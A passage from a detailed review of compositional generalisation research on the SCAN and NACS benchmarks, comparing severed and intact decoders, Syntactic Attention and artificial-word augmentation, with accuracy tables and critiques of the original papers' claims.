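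Their other prediction was that less powerful decoders, if equipped with attention, would generalise better to unseen combinations of actions. They reasoned that a decoder that captures long-range dependencies well might pick up accidental patterns in the training outputs. The jump split contains an obvious example, since JUMP appears in training only as a complete output and is therefore always followed by the stop symbol. An intact decoder could learn to stop whenever its last action was JUMP. Severing should therefore have helped on this split, but the GRU and the LSTM both did worse.

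Over the three held-out splits, severing the decoder from its own output raised the mean score in four of nine comparisons and lowered it in five. Three of the four gains came from the simple RNN, while the LSTM did worse on all three splits. Simpler cells had no advantage either. Among the intact attention networks, the simple RNN did worst on both the length and jump splits. Bastings and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their introduction that simpler models do better on SCAN, "as predicted".

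Experiments with other architectures gave equally mixed results. Dessì and Baroni trained convolutional networks, which process a fixed window of neighbouring items at each layer, and varied how many outputs the decoder's window covered. They expected wide windows to help. On the jump split, the network with the widest windows in both encoder and decoder did best. But on another split, in which "around" and "right" never occur together in training, the decoder with the narrowest window did best, and they could not explain why.

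*LAGr* (Jámbor and Bahdanau, 2022) is based on a related hypothesis, that a network generalises more systematically if it makes its predictions independently of each other. The system labels all the parts of a graph of the sentence's meaning at once, instead of writing out a formula symbol by symbol. On COGS's test of new combinations, this raised an LSTM's accuracy from 26.1% to 71.4% in one configuration and 39.0% in the other. A Transformer improved only from 80.6% to 82.5%, which is within the variation between runs. As with severing on SCAN, the benefit depended heavily on the network. The change from a sequence to a graph may also have helped the LSTM in other ways.

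### Adding a few longer "jump" commands

The prediction holds up better when the training data contain some evidence of how "jump" behaves. Bastings and colleagues repeated Lake and Baroni's experiment of adding a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set, and tested on all the "jump" commands except the 32 used for this purpose. The table gives mean sequence accuracy, in per cent, by the number of added commands.

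| Attention network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 3.5 | 35.0 | 48.6 | 77.6 | 89.2 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| RNN, severed | 2.7 | 29.5 | 53.3 | 82.4 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| GRU | 12.5 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 80.3 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| GRU, severed | 0.7 | 70.9 | 61.3 | 83.5 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| LSTM | 7.8 | 40.2 | 37.7 | 50.3 | 62.2 | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| LSTM, severed | 0.8 | 39.0 | 43.6 | 66.0 | 86.1 | 98.7 | 99.8 |

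With one or two added commands, neither kind of decoder is consistently ahead. With four or more, the decoder that cannot see its own output has the higher mean for all three cell types. Its advantage is clearest at eight, where it is about 10 points for the RNN, 11 for the GRU and 24 for the LSTM. This is the best evidence in the study that a simpler decoder can generalise better.

One possible explanation is that an intact decoder must learn both when to produce JUMP and how to continue after receiving JUMP as its previous action, while a severed decoder must learn only when to produce it. That would also fit the results with no added commands, where a severed decoder has no advantage because it hardly ever produces JUMP at the right moment. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these networks.

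Attention mattered far more than the output connection. Even with 32 added commands, the networks without attention reached only 1.4% (RNN), 42.4% (GRU) and 21.3% (LSTM).

Bastings and colleagues compare their results with figures from an early version of Lake and Baroni's paper, which gave 15.3% with 8 added commands and 70.2% with 16. The final version gives 38.3% and 77.8% for the network that had done best on the jump split, an LSTM with attention. The fairest comparison is therefore with Bastings and colleagues' intact LSTM, which scored 62.2% and 94.0%. Its advantage with 8 commands is about 24 points, whereas comparing their intact GRU with the early figure would give an advantage of 73 points.

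The scores are also too high for a learner that only stores phrases. One added command contains at most two new phrases with "jump". Even a learner that perfectly remembered everything it had seen could then translate at most about 13% of the remaining "jump" commands, whereas the six attention networks averaged between 29.5% and 70.9%. With four added commands, such a learner could translate at most about 40%, and the networks scored between 50.3% and 83.5%. The networks must have applied some of what they had learned from "walk", "look" and "run" to "jump".

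This partly addresses Lake and Baroni's complaint that networks need many examples, but the improvement is still gradual, as it was in their runs.

### From an unnecessary connection to a shortcut

A network can score 100% on the random split without receiving its previous outputs. This result holds for three kinds of cell and in every run, and the weaknesses of early stopping do not affect it. A perfect score on the random split is therefore not evidence that a network uses its previous outputs.

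Bastings and colleagues also concluded that a network can succeed by a simple strategy, such as moving a pointer and translating word by word. The scores of the networks whose decoders could not see their previous output are consistent with this. But a network that had learned SCAN's actual rules would do just as well under the same restriction, because none of those rules refers to the previous output.

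The experiment also doesn't show how an ordinary network solves the task. Bastings and colleagues compared separately trained networks, and an ordinary network may rely on its previous actions even though one that cannot see them does not need them. Finding out would require intervening in a trained network, for example by feeding it a wrong previous action and checking whether its next action changes.

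The jump split is a better guide to whether the severed networks had learned rules. The severed GRU translated every test command correctly on the random split but only 0.7% of those on the jump split. Adding one command to the training data raised the jump-split figure to 70.9%, with a spread of 11.5 points. A single example could hardly have helped so much if the network had learned nothing general about words such as "twice" and "around". It may mainly have had too little evidence that "jump" works like the other verbs.

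The missing connection doesn't explain the failure either, since decoders without output feedback can fail almost completely on "jump" or mostly succeed, depending on how the rest of the network represents words. Russin and colleagues built a network whose decoder updates its state by *s*ᵢ = *g*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ), so it also doesn't receive its previous action. The main difference from the severed GRU is that it chooses each action from representations of single words that contain no information about their neighbours. Its median accuracy on the jump split was 91.0% over 25 runs, though some poor runs lowered the mean to 78.4%.

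Hiding a decoder's earlier outputs from it can expose a weakness only if the task depends on those outputs. Bastings and colleagues created such a task by reversing SCAN, on which the same networks without access to their earlier outputs did far worse than the intact ones.

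## NACS: the same data with input and output exchanged

Bastings and colleagues created NACS, which is SCAN spelled backwards, by swapping the input and output of every SCAN example. For instance, the network is given JUMP JUMP and must output "jump twice". The 20,910 pairs and the four splits stay the same, but most inputs now have more than one right answer.

### Several commands for one action sequence

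Lake and Baroni designed SCAN so that each command has exactly one action sequence, but several commands can share the same sequence. "x and y" always means the same as "y after x", so each of the 20,808 commands with two phrases shares its actions with at least one other command. For example, WALK JUMP can be written as "walk and jump" or as "jump after walk". The correct next word therefore depends on what the network has already written, since "walk" must be followed by "and" here, and "jump" by "after".

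Bastings and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. If *X* is still the command and *Y* the actions, then

*p*(*X* | *Y*) ∝ *p*(*Y* | *X*) *p*(*X*)

The first factor on the right is SCAN's own mapping, a simple function that equals one if the command yields those actions and zero otherwise. The second factor, *p*(*X*), is the probability of the command before the actions are known. It doesn't matter in SCAN, where the command is given. In NACS the network has to produce the command, so it must also learn the structure of the command language, including that "turn left left" is not a command. Whether a word is possible at one position depends on the words at the others.

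For WALK JUMP, each of the three positions has two equally likely words. Choosing each word independently gives eight combinations, of which only two are correct. Others, such as "walk after jump", are valid commands with the wrong meaning. The measure *C* from Huang and colleagues is zero throughout SCAN but two bits here. Each of the three positions has one bit of uncertainty, and so does the whole command (3 − 1 = 2).

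With more valid commands, the mixtures can stop being grammatical. The sequence LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN has 14 valid commands, all beginning with "turn".

| Valid commands | Number | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn around left | 1 | around | left |
| turn opposite left twice | 1 | opposite | left |
| turn opposite left and/after turn opposite left | 2 | opposite | left |
| turn opposite left and/after turn left twice | 2 | opposite | left |
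| turn left twice and/after turn left twice | 2 | left | twice |
| turn left twice and/after turn opposite left | 2 | left | twice |
| turn left thrice and/after turn left | 2 | left | thrice |
| turn left and/after turn left thrice | 2 | left | and/after |

Suppose all 14 commands are equally likely and a decoder picks the most likely word at each position without regard to the other positions. The most likely second word is "left", which is in that position in 8 of the 14 commands. The most likely third word is also "left", with 6 of the 14, so the decoder outputs "turn left left". All six commands with "left" in third place have "around" or "opposite" in second place, but the decoder cannot use that fact.

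A decoder that receives its own output can rule those six out. Once it has written "turn left", eight commands remain. The most likely next word is "twice", which comes next in four of them. The decoder can then finish with, for example, "turn left twice and turn left twice".

The severed decoder doesn't receive its previous output word, so it is in the same position as the first decoder. On SCAN, each input has only one correct translation, so the hidden state could stand in for the missing word. On NACS, an input can have several correct translations, and the hidden state can't show which word was chosen because it depends only on the input and the number of steps taken. If "left" and "opposite" are both possible at the second step, the third step is the same whichever one the decoder outputs.

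### Grading by converting the command back

Several commands can produce the same action sequence, so comparing the output with a single reference would mark some correct answers wrong. Bastings and colleagues therefore apply SCAN's interpretation rules to the network's output and count it as correct if the result matches the input action sequence. They call this "back-mapping". If the input is LTURN JUMP and the original command was "jump left", the answer "turn left and jump" also counts as correct.

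On the jump split, strict matching would limit even a perfect network to a score of at most about 50%. The test set contains 7,706 commands but at most 3,863 different action sequences, because each "and" command has an "after" counterpart that produces the same actions. A network that always gives the same answer to the same input could match at most one command in each pair.

### Results on the four splits

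Bastings and colleagues predicted that severed networks would still solve SCAN but fail on NACS. They trained the same nine networks as before, three times each. The table gives mean accuracy on NACS in per cent, with the spread across runs.

| Network | Random | "Turn left" | Length | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, no attention | 26.9 ± 0.2 | 26.4 ± 12.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRU, no attention | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 47.5 ± 4.7 | 12.9 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
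| LSTM, no attention | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 42.9 ± 2.9 | 10.9 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| RNN, attention | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 44.1 ± 0.9 | 19.4 ± 0.7 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| RNN, attention, severed | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 1.0 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRU, attention | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 55.9 ± 3.5 | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GRU, attention, severed | 51.2 ± 1.2 | 16.9 ± 1.2 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| LSTM, attention | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 48.3 ± 1.7 | 17.1 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
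| LSTM, attention, severed | 38.9 ± 0.9 | 17.2 ± 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The prediction was right. On the random split, where all six attention networks had scored 100.0% on SCAN, severing the output connection lowered accuracy by 39 points for the RNN, 49 for the GRU and 60 for the LSTM. These drops are many times larger than the spread between runs. For the GRU and the LSTM, the output connection mattered far more on this split than attention did, since both scored about 99% without attention.

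One likely reason that severed networks got as much as 61.1% right is that many inputs have only two valid commands. If a decoder gives the words of one command slightly higher probability at every position, choosing the most likely word each time will produce that command in full. Bastings and colleagues did not analyse the errors, so this is a guess.

On "turn left", the severed RNN and GRU beat their intact versions on SCAN, scoring above 90%, but on NACS they scored below 20% while the intact networks scored 44.1% and 55.9%.

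The length split is an exception to the paper's summary, which reports "consistently lower accuracies" on NACS for all tasks. The RNN with attention scored 19.4% on NACS and 9.6% on SCAN, and the LSTM with attention also did slightly better on NACS. In the reversed split, the test inputs have 24 to 48 actions, more than any in training, but the outputs are commands of at most nine words, a length that already appears in training. Stopping too early, which explained much of the failure on SCAN, should therefore be less of a problem here.

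On the jump split, no network exceeded 0.3% accuracy. Adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training data helped much less than it had on SCAN. The next table shows accuracy in per cent by number of added commands.

| Attention network | NACS, 4 | NACS, 8 | NACS, 16 | NACS, 32 | SCAN, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 24.7 | 43.7 | 57.1 | 69.1 | 99.8 |
| RNN, severed | 2.4 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 15.9 | 100.0 |
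| GRU | 11.0 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 42.0 | 99.6 |
| GRU, severed | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 100.0 |
| LSTM | 6.6 | 12.5 | 21.8 | 34.2 | 98.6 |
| LSTM, severed | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 99.8 |

With 32 added commands, severed networks had the best scores on SCAN and by far the worst on NACS. Intact networks also struggled on NACS. A GRU could translate almost any "jump" command into actions, but wrote a correct command for only 42.0% of the reversed inputs. This result is better evidence than the severed networks' scores that NACS is harder for ordinary networks, because intact networks have the memory for earlier outputs that the task requires.

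Bastings and colleagues also wrote that NACS favours more advanced models, which better capture long-range dependencies in the output. This holds for the output connection but not for the recurrent cell. With attention, the simple RNN matched the GRU on the random split and did slightly better on the length split. With 32 added commands, it was 27 points ahead of the GRU, and the LSTM came last.

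### Test inputs that already occur in training

Reversing SCAN also creates a problem that the 2018 paper doesn't discuss. On SCAN's random split, most two-phrase test commands have an equivalent in the training set, and on NACS equivalent commands have the same input. After a tenth of the training examples were set aside for validation, about 72% of all examples were left for training. So for at least about 72% of the two-phrase test items, the network had seen the same action sequence in training, paired with a command that counts as correct under back-mapping, and could get the item right from memory.

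The "turn left" split has a similar leak. It keeps every longer command with "turn left" out of training, but many of their action sequences also belong to commands that stay in:

- "Turn left twice" has the same actions as "turn opposite left".
- "Turn left and jump" has the same actions as "jump left".
- "Turn left and jump twice" has the same actions as "jump left and jump".

Such cases make up 495 of the 1,208 test commands, or 41%. A network that had only memorised its training data could therefore score close to 41% without ever using "turn left" in a longer command. The intact attention networks scored between 44.1% and 55.9%, so these results are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem.

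The jump and length splits have no such leak. Only the word "jump" yields JUMP, and equivalent commands always have the same number of actions, so all the alternatives end up in the test set together.

### The comparison with machine translation

Bastings and colleagues argued that NACS is the more realistic dataset because practical tasks such as machine translation also require a network to keep track of its output. To support this, they repeated Lake and Baroni's English-French experiment in both directions, with intact and severed networks.

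They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human reference translation, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. They also repeated the test with the invented word "daxy" and measured the percentage of the eight new sentences that each network translated correctly.

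| Network and direction | BLEU, intact | BLEU, severed | "Daxy", intact | "Daxy", severed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, English to French | 29.1 | 27.5 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| GRU, English to French | 32.1 | 30.2 | 70.8 | 58.3 |
| LSTM, English to French | 31.5 | 28.7 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| RNN, French to English | 34.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| GRU, French to English | 37.5 | 35.9 | 54.2 | 45.8 |
| LSTM, French to English | 36.9 | 34.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

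Severing lowered BLEU in all six comparisons, so earlier outputs help in translation, as they do on NACS. The LSTM lost the most on both tasks. But the losses in translation were small. The GRU lost 1.9 points translating from English to French, about 6% of its score, whereas it lost almost half its score on the random split of NACS. By this comparison, translation is closer to SCAN, where severing did not lower the score on the random split.

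However, a translation with one wrong word keeps most of its BLEU score, while a command with one wrong word usually scores zero. If Bastings and colleagues had counted only perfect translations, severing might have appeared to hurt performance more. The importance of earlier outputs also varies between translation experiments. In Huang and colleagues' study, a Transformer that predicted each word independently lost over 15 BLEU points on English-to-German translation.

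The "daxy" results improved greatly on Lake and Baroni's, whose network had translated one sentence in eight (12.5%). Bastings and colleagues attribute the GRU's 70.8% to training in small batches and early stopping. But these figures are weak evidence about the effect of severing. Three runs on eight sentences give 24 translations, so the GRU's drop from 70.8% to 58.3% is a difference of three translations. The networks did no better on eight sentences with the ordinary word "tired". The intact GRU got 62.5% right into French and 33.3% into English, and the severed one 66.7% and 25.0%. This makes it doubtful that the novelty of "daxy" was the main difficulty.

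*Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) asks whether improvements on SCAN carry over to translation. It agrees with Bastings and colleagues that one can easily tailor a network to SCAN and make it worse at general tasks. But changes that helped on SCAN without harming ordinary translation brought gains where training data were scarce. SCAN can therefore be of some use for realistic tasks, even though it places no demands on output memory.

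### What a failure on NACS shows

Bastings and colleagues use the severed networks' poor results on NACS to argue that a perfect SCAN score doesn't imply strong generalisation. The results do show that a network can be perfect on SCAN's random split and still lack something other tasks require, namely memory for its own output. Lacking that memory is different from being unable to compose meanings.

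A severed network that had learned all of SCAN's interpretation rules could in principle work out all 14 valid commands for four left turns. Training on a mixture of those commands would still push it towards the most common word at each position, so it would write "turn left left". This failure would be due to the missing connection, so we can't infer from the same failure in a real network whether that network had solved SCAN by rules or by a shortcut.

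Vegner and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which one component of a system may have systematic representations but a later component prevents them from showing in the output. They compare it to a young child who knows that a hidden object still exists but doesn't act on that knowledge because of distraction or lack of interest. In their view, only examining the system's internal representations can show whether an ability is missing or blocked.

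A simple control, which Bastings and colleagues did not run, would be to keep only one command for each action sequence, such as the shortest, with ties broken alphabetically. Each input would then determine every word of the output, so a severed network could in principle produce it correctly. If severed networks still failed, the ambiguity could no longer be the explanation.

A list of phrases is enough to solve the random split of NACS too. A learner that knows the actions of all 102 phrases can cut the input where both parts are on its list, then join the two phrases with "and", without ever needing "after". Given JUMP JUMP JUMP LTURN LTURN, it would cut after the third action and write "jump thrice and turn left twice". Success on NACS does rule out a decoder that works without any record of its output, but the intact networks' 99.8% on the random split is no better evidence of learned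 rules than 100% on SCAN.

The held-out splits are more informative. On the jump split with 32 added commands, the intact networks had the output memory and some evidence that "jump" is a verb, but they still made many mistakes. It's hard to say how many of these mistakes are failures of composition, since the reversed task also requires a network to find the boundary between phrases and count repetitions in its input.

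### Later use

Researchers took up the criticism of SCAN more readily than its replacement, NACS. Vegner and colleagues' survey has a paragraph headed "SCAN, NACS", but it discusses only SCAN's splits and the argument that simple tricks can solve them. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* likewise cites the 2018 paper for its warning about SCAN.

At least two later studies report scores on NACS. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) used it to test a method that creates extra training examples by recombining real ones. If two fragments appear in the same context somewhere in the data, the method substitutes one for the other elsewhere. "Jump" and "walk" each appear as a one-word command paired with its action, so the method can turn an example with "walk" into one with "jump".

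Without these extra examples, an LSTM with attention scored 0% in both directions on both splits Andreas tried. With them, it scored 87% on SCAN's jump split and 67% on the NACS version. On a split that keeps "around right" out of training, it scored 82% in both directions. Andreas calls the measure "sequence match" but doesn't say whether it includes back-mapping. Strict matching on the full jump test set would cap the score at about 50%, so he must have either accepted alternative commands or removed the duplicates.

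The second study, *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023), is harder to interpret. It examined whether different tests of compositional generalisation rank the same six models in the same order, and included NACS in an appendix. It reports that, on the NACS jump split, T5 scored 95.8% and BART 67.6%, while the other four models scored close to zero. Only T5 and BART had been pre-trained, both on large amounts of text. On SCAN's jump split, T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%.

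Sun and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order. They found surprisingly little agreement between SCAN and NACS, except on the length split, where τ was 0.73. They suspect the length split was an exception because many models fail on both versions.

These scores can't be compared safely with those from 2018, because either the grading or the direction of the task must differ from the paper's description. The paper labels the scores as exact-match accuracy, but T5's 95.8% is far above the 50% that exact matching would allow on the full reversed jump set. The paper's example of NACS also has a command as the input and actions as the output, which is SCAN. If these are scores on the reversed task, NACS and SCAN measure different abilities in practice.

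## Harder held-out splits and the alignment networks that pass them

Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, objected that the jump split, which two of them had designed, mainly tests how quickly a network learns a new word. Networks failed on it because they did not learn to represent "jump" as similar to "walk" and "run", so they could not apply what they had learned about those verbs. Loula and colleagues regarded this as more a problem of word learning than of composition, so they built four new splits in which every word is familiar and only a combination of words is new.

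### Four splits made of familiar words

The new splits rely on "around" and "opposite", which are second-order modifiers. "Right" modifies a verb, and "around" modifies what "right" does to the verb. SCAN treats left and right symmetrically, so a learner trained on "jump right", "jump left" and "jump around left" has enough information to infer "jump around right".

Loula and colleagues tested Lake and Baroni's best overall network, a two-layer LSTM without attention. The table shows its mean sequence accuracy over five runs, in per cent, with the spread. "Verb" stands for "jump", "walk", "look" or "run".

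| Held-out phrase | Related phrases in training | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | 1,173 | 98.43 ± 0.54 |
| verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 4,476 | 23.49 ± 8.09 |
| verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 4,476 | 47.62 ± 17.72 |
| verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 4,476 | 2.46 ± 2.68 |

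These scores come from a slightly reduced dataset. "Turn" works differently from the four verbs, and Loula and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they removed the matching "turn" commands, such as "turn around right", from both training and test.

Every test command in these splits contains at least one phrase that never occurs in training. A learner that relied on a list of known phrases would therefore score zero on all four splits, so the network's score of 98.43% on "jump around right" is good evidence that it had learned something more general than whole phrases. Its training data included "jump" in many other commands and "around right" with three other verbs, and the network could combine the two.

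On the "around right" split, the network had learned both words well, but no verb had appeared with the pair in training, and accuracy fell to 2.46%. Some of the mistakes were odd. For example, the network translated "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but when given "walk around right" alone, it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn.

Loula and colleagues listed the splits in expected order of increasing difficulty, but the network did better on "opposite right" than on plain "right". They suggest that "around right" is harder than "opposite right" partly because the network must repeat the steps four times instead of two. Length can't be the whole explanation, because on the "right" split the network was trained on "run left" and "run opposite right" and still usually failed on the shorter command "run right".

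The network transferred a pattern from one verb to another much more easily. In a second experiment, Loula and colleagues kept the "jump around right" test set and varied how many other verbs appeared with "around right" in training. One verb, "look", was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on "jump". The network seems to have needed an example of "around right" with some verb before it could extend the pattern to others by analogy.

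Even a single verb in the new pattern appears in about 1,100 distinct commands, so Loula and colleagues also added smaller numbers of "look around right" commands. Accuracy reached about 70% with 64 examples and peaked only at 512. They took this gradual rise as a sign that the network was accumulating evidence about particular cases instead of combining the rules for "around" and "right".

### Syntactic Attention

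Russin and colleagues tried to solve the jump split by changing the network. Ordinary attention uses the same encoder states to select a word and to translate it. Their network, Syntactic Attention, uses a separate stream for each task. The first estimates *p*(*j* → *i* | *x*), the probability that word *j* of the command *x* is the relevant one for action *i*. The second estimates *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ⱼ), the probability of each action given that word alone.

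The network produces an action in five steps:

1. A linear layer turns each word into a translation vector, *m*ⱼ = *W* *x*ⱼ, which contains no information about the other words.
2. A bidirectional LSTM reads the command from both ends. The network describes position *j* by a second vector, *h*ⱼ, which joins the forward state after word *j* − 1 to the backward state after word *j* + 1. This vector describes the surroundings of word *j* and leaves out the word itself.
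3. The decoder compares its state *s*ᵢ with each *h*ⱼ and gives word *j* the weight αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢ · *h*ₖ).
4. The network averages the translation vectors with these weights, *d*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *m*ⱼ, and chooses the action from *d*ᵢ alone.
5. It averages the other vectors with the same weights, *c*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ, and uses the result to update the decoder's state for the next action.

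In the jump split, the words "jump" and "twice" never appear side by side in training, but the network can still translate "jump twice". The alignment stream can learn from "walk twice" to put its weight on the first word for two steps, and the translation stream can learn from the isolated command "jump" that "jump" yields JUMP. Together they produce JUMP JUMP.

In *Compositional generalization by factorizing alignment and translation*, the published version of the paper, Russin, Jo and colleagues (2020) describe this as turning one difficult problem into two easier ones. "Jump twice" as a whole is unlike anything in training, but the correct alignment and translation of each word are familiar.

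Over 25 runs on the jump split, median accuracy was 91.0% but mean accuracy was only 78.4%, because most runs were nearly perfect and a few failed badly. Russin and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the network encodes "jump" have large effects on longer commands. This is possible because the alignment stream still uses "jump" when encoding neighbouring words. In "jump twice", for example, the vector for "twice" depends on "jump". Adding one "jump" command raised mean accuracy to 84.4%, and adding two raised it to 100.0%. With two added commands, the ordinary attention GRU of Bastings and colleagues had reached 67.8%.

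Russin and colleagues also tested whether the separation was responsible for the improvement. When they let a recurrent network process the words before translation, so that each translation vector contained information about neighbouring words, mean accuracy on the jump split fell to 42.3%. When they kept the isolated word vectors but also gave the final layer access to *c*ᵢ, the mean was 88.7%, no worse than the original design's, though from only five runs. The network seems to need a representation of each word without its context, but having other information as well doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

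Syntactic Attention had uneven results on the splits from Loula and colleagues. It scored 98.9% on "jump around right" and 99.1% on "right", but 28.9% on "around right", with a spread of 34.8 points. On "opposite right" it scored 10.5%, compared with 47.6% for the ordinary LSTM. Russin and colleagues point out that these last two splits break the symmetry the network has to rely on, because one of the modifiers never appears with "right".

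*Transcoding compositionally* (Korrel, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) offers a more specific explanation, based on a similar network. Its attention selects exactly one word at each step, which makes mistakes easy to trace. Without any "around right" examples in training, the network translated 36.23% of the "jump around right" commands correctly, compared with 0.26% for an ordinary attention network. Most of its errors occurred because it produced a right turn when the attention selected "right" but a left turn when the attention selected "around". In training, "around" had always come with "left", so the network could treat "around" as another word for "left" without making a mistake.

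Syntactic Attention could use the same shortcut, since nothing in its design prevents it from translating "around" as LTURN. Russin and colleagues did not report whether it did.

Korrel and colleagues also repeated the experiment of adding "look around right" commands gradually. Their network levelled off at 16 examples and gained only about five more points by 512, while the ordinary network gained about 50 over the same range. The slow improvement Loula and colleagues observed therefore depends partly on the network they used.

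### Stricter separation

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, built a close variant of Syntactic Attention that, like the original, gives each word one vector for alignment and another for translation. They also penalised large vectors and added random noise to the vectors during training. This limits how much information each vector can carry, so the alignment vectors can hold little information about which verb they represent.

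Their network scored 98.8% on the jump split, with a spread of 1.4 points. With different settings, it scored 83.2% on "around right". Without the penalty and noise, accuracy on the jump split fell to 14.1%.

Their decoder does not receive its previous action. They removed this connection because an action such as JUMP reveals the verb in the command, and the alignment stream is not supposed to have that information. When they restored the connection, accuracy on the jump split fell to 68.8%. In the ordinary GRU of Bastings and colleagues, however, the same connection had helped on this split.

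White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, made the separation complete. Before deciding on an alignment, their network replaces each word with a symbol for its class, so that "walk left after run" becomes "verb direction after verb". It then computes the probability of the whole output as

*p*(*Y* | *X*) = ∏ᵢ Σⱼ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ⱼ) *p*(*j* → *i* | word classes)

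where the last factor depends only on the classes of the command's words and of the earlier actions. The alignment stream can't treat "jump" differently from "walk", because both arrive as the same symbol. The translation stream has a matching constraint, which makes "jump" exactly as likely to yield JUMP as "run" is to yield RUN.

This network scored 100% on both the jump split and "around right". But White and Cotterell had to specify in advance which words belong together, the four verbs for the jump split and the two directions for "around right", which is most of what a network has to learn on these splits. They call this requirement a key limitation, since such groups are hard to specify for real language. Even with this help, the network scored only 28.5% on the length split, because grouping "jump" with the other verbs doesn't help a network produce correct outputs longer than those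 it was trained on.

### Artificial words

Auersperger and Pecina (2021), in *Solving SCAN Tasks with Data Augmentation and Input Embeddings*, used a simpler network and more varied training data to solve all the splits that hold out a word or a combination of words, but not the length split. They made two changes to an ordinary LSTM with attention. The decoder still uses encoder states to choose where to attend, but it receives the embedding of the input word at that position, which contains no information about the neighbouring words. They also added random noise to the embeddings during training.

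Unlike Li and colleagues, they used one set of embeddings for both purposes and let the decoder see its previous output, so their network is less strictly divided than Syntactic Attention.

Their third change was to the training data. For the jump split, they invented up to 100 verbs, such as "action1" with the output ACTION1, and substituted them for the real ones in training commands. For the other splits, they invented directions in the same way. The network then has to learn what "twice" does to dozens of verbs, or what "around" does to dozens of directions. They never added the held-out phrases to the training data.

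The next table compares these results with those of the earlier networks. It gives mean sequence accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Jump | "jump around right" | "right" | "opposite right" | "around right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 0.1 | 98.4 | 23.5 | 47.6 | 2.5 |
| Convolutional network | 69.2 | – | – | – | 56.7 |
| Syntactic Attention | 78.4 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 10.5 | 28.9 |
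| Li and colleagues | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 89.3 | 83.2 |
| LSTM with attention, no artificial words | 0.1 | 83.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, 100 artificial words | 57.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Auersperger and Pecina's full model, 75 artificial words | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the artificial words, which raised the ordinary attention network's accuracy on "around right" from 0.0% to 98.7% without any change to its architecture. This fits the explanation that Korrel and colleagues gave for their network's errors. If "around" appears with dozens of directions in training, a network that treats it as another word for "left" will make training errors. "Right" is then one more direction to use in a pattern the network has learned with many others, much as "jump" was one more verb in the second experiment by Loula and colleagues.

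Architecture also mattered on the jump split. With 100 artificial verbs, networks that attended to input embeddings averaged 99.4% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for those that attended to encoder states. Removing the noise had a smaller effect, lowering the full model's accuracy on this split from 98.9% to 89.1%, and made its results vary much more between runs.

Another of their experiments suggests how literal the translation step can be. They removed the network's output layer and instead chose each action by comparing the attended word's vector directly with the action vectors. With only ten artificial directions, this change raised accuracy on "around right" from 59.5% to 90.4%. The advantage disappeared when they added more directions.

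Inventing dozens of words arguably changes the test. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge that this may seem problematic, but argue that the network still has to use "jump" in new contexts or combine "around" with "right" for the first time. They are less sure whether their success means that the network has mastered composition or that the modified task no longer tests for it.

They suspect that current methods, including their own, succeed on these splits "without using much compositionality". A network only needs to align and translate, that is, to attend to the correct positions and convert each attended word into an action. They grant that this involves some composition, but once a network has learned the complicated part, such as what "around" does, it only has to combine that with the identity of one other word.

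On this view, the splits from Loula and colleagues have the same weakness as the jump split they were meant to improve on. Because "right" translates directly to RTURN, a network can learn the pattern of "around" from other directions and fill in RTURN for "around right", even though the command looks like a combination of two rules.

### "Around left twice"

Auersperger and Pecina therefore proposed a split that holds out "around left twice" and "around right twice". The words "around" and "twice" have no corresponding actions and only determine how often, and in what order, the network should translate the other words.

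By this definition, 3,890 of SCAN's 20,910 commands go into the test set. The training set still has plenty of evidence for both rules. "Twice" remains in 24 phrases, such as "jump opposite left twice", and "around" remains in 20, half of them with "thrice". A learner can infer that "jump around left" takes four turns and four jumps, and that "twice" repeats whatever it modifies.

All three of their networks failed. The figures are means over five runs.

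| Network | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 10.05 ± 2.30 |
| With noise and input embeddings as attention values | 8.78 ± 2.48 |
| The same, with 100 artificial directions | 5.53 ± 2.12 |

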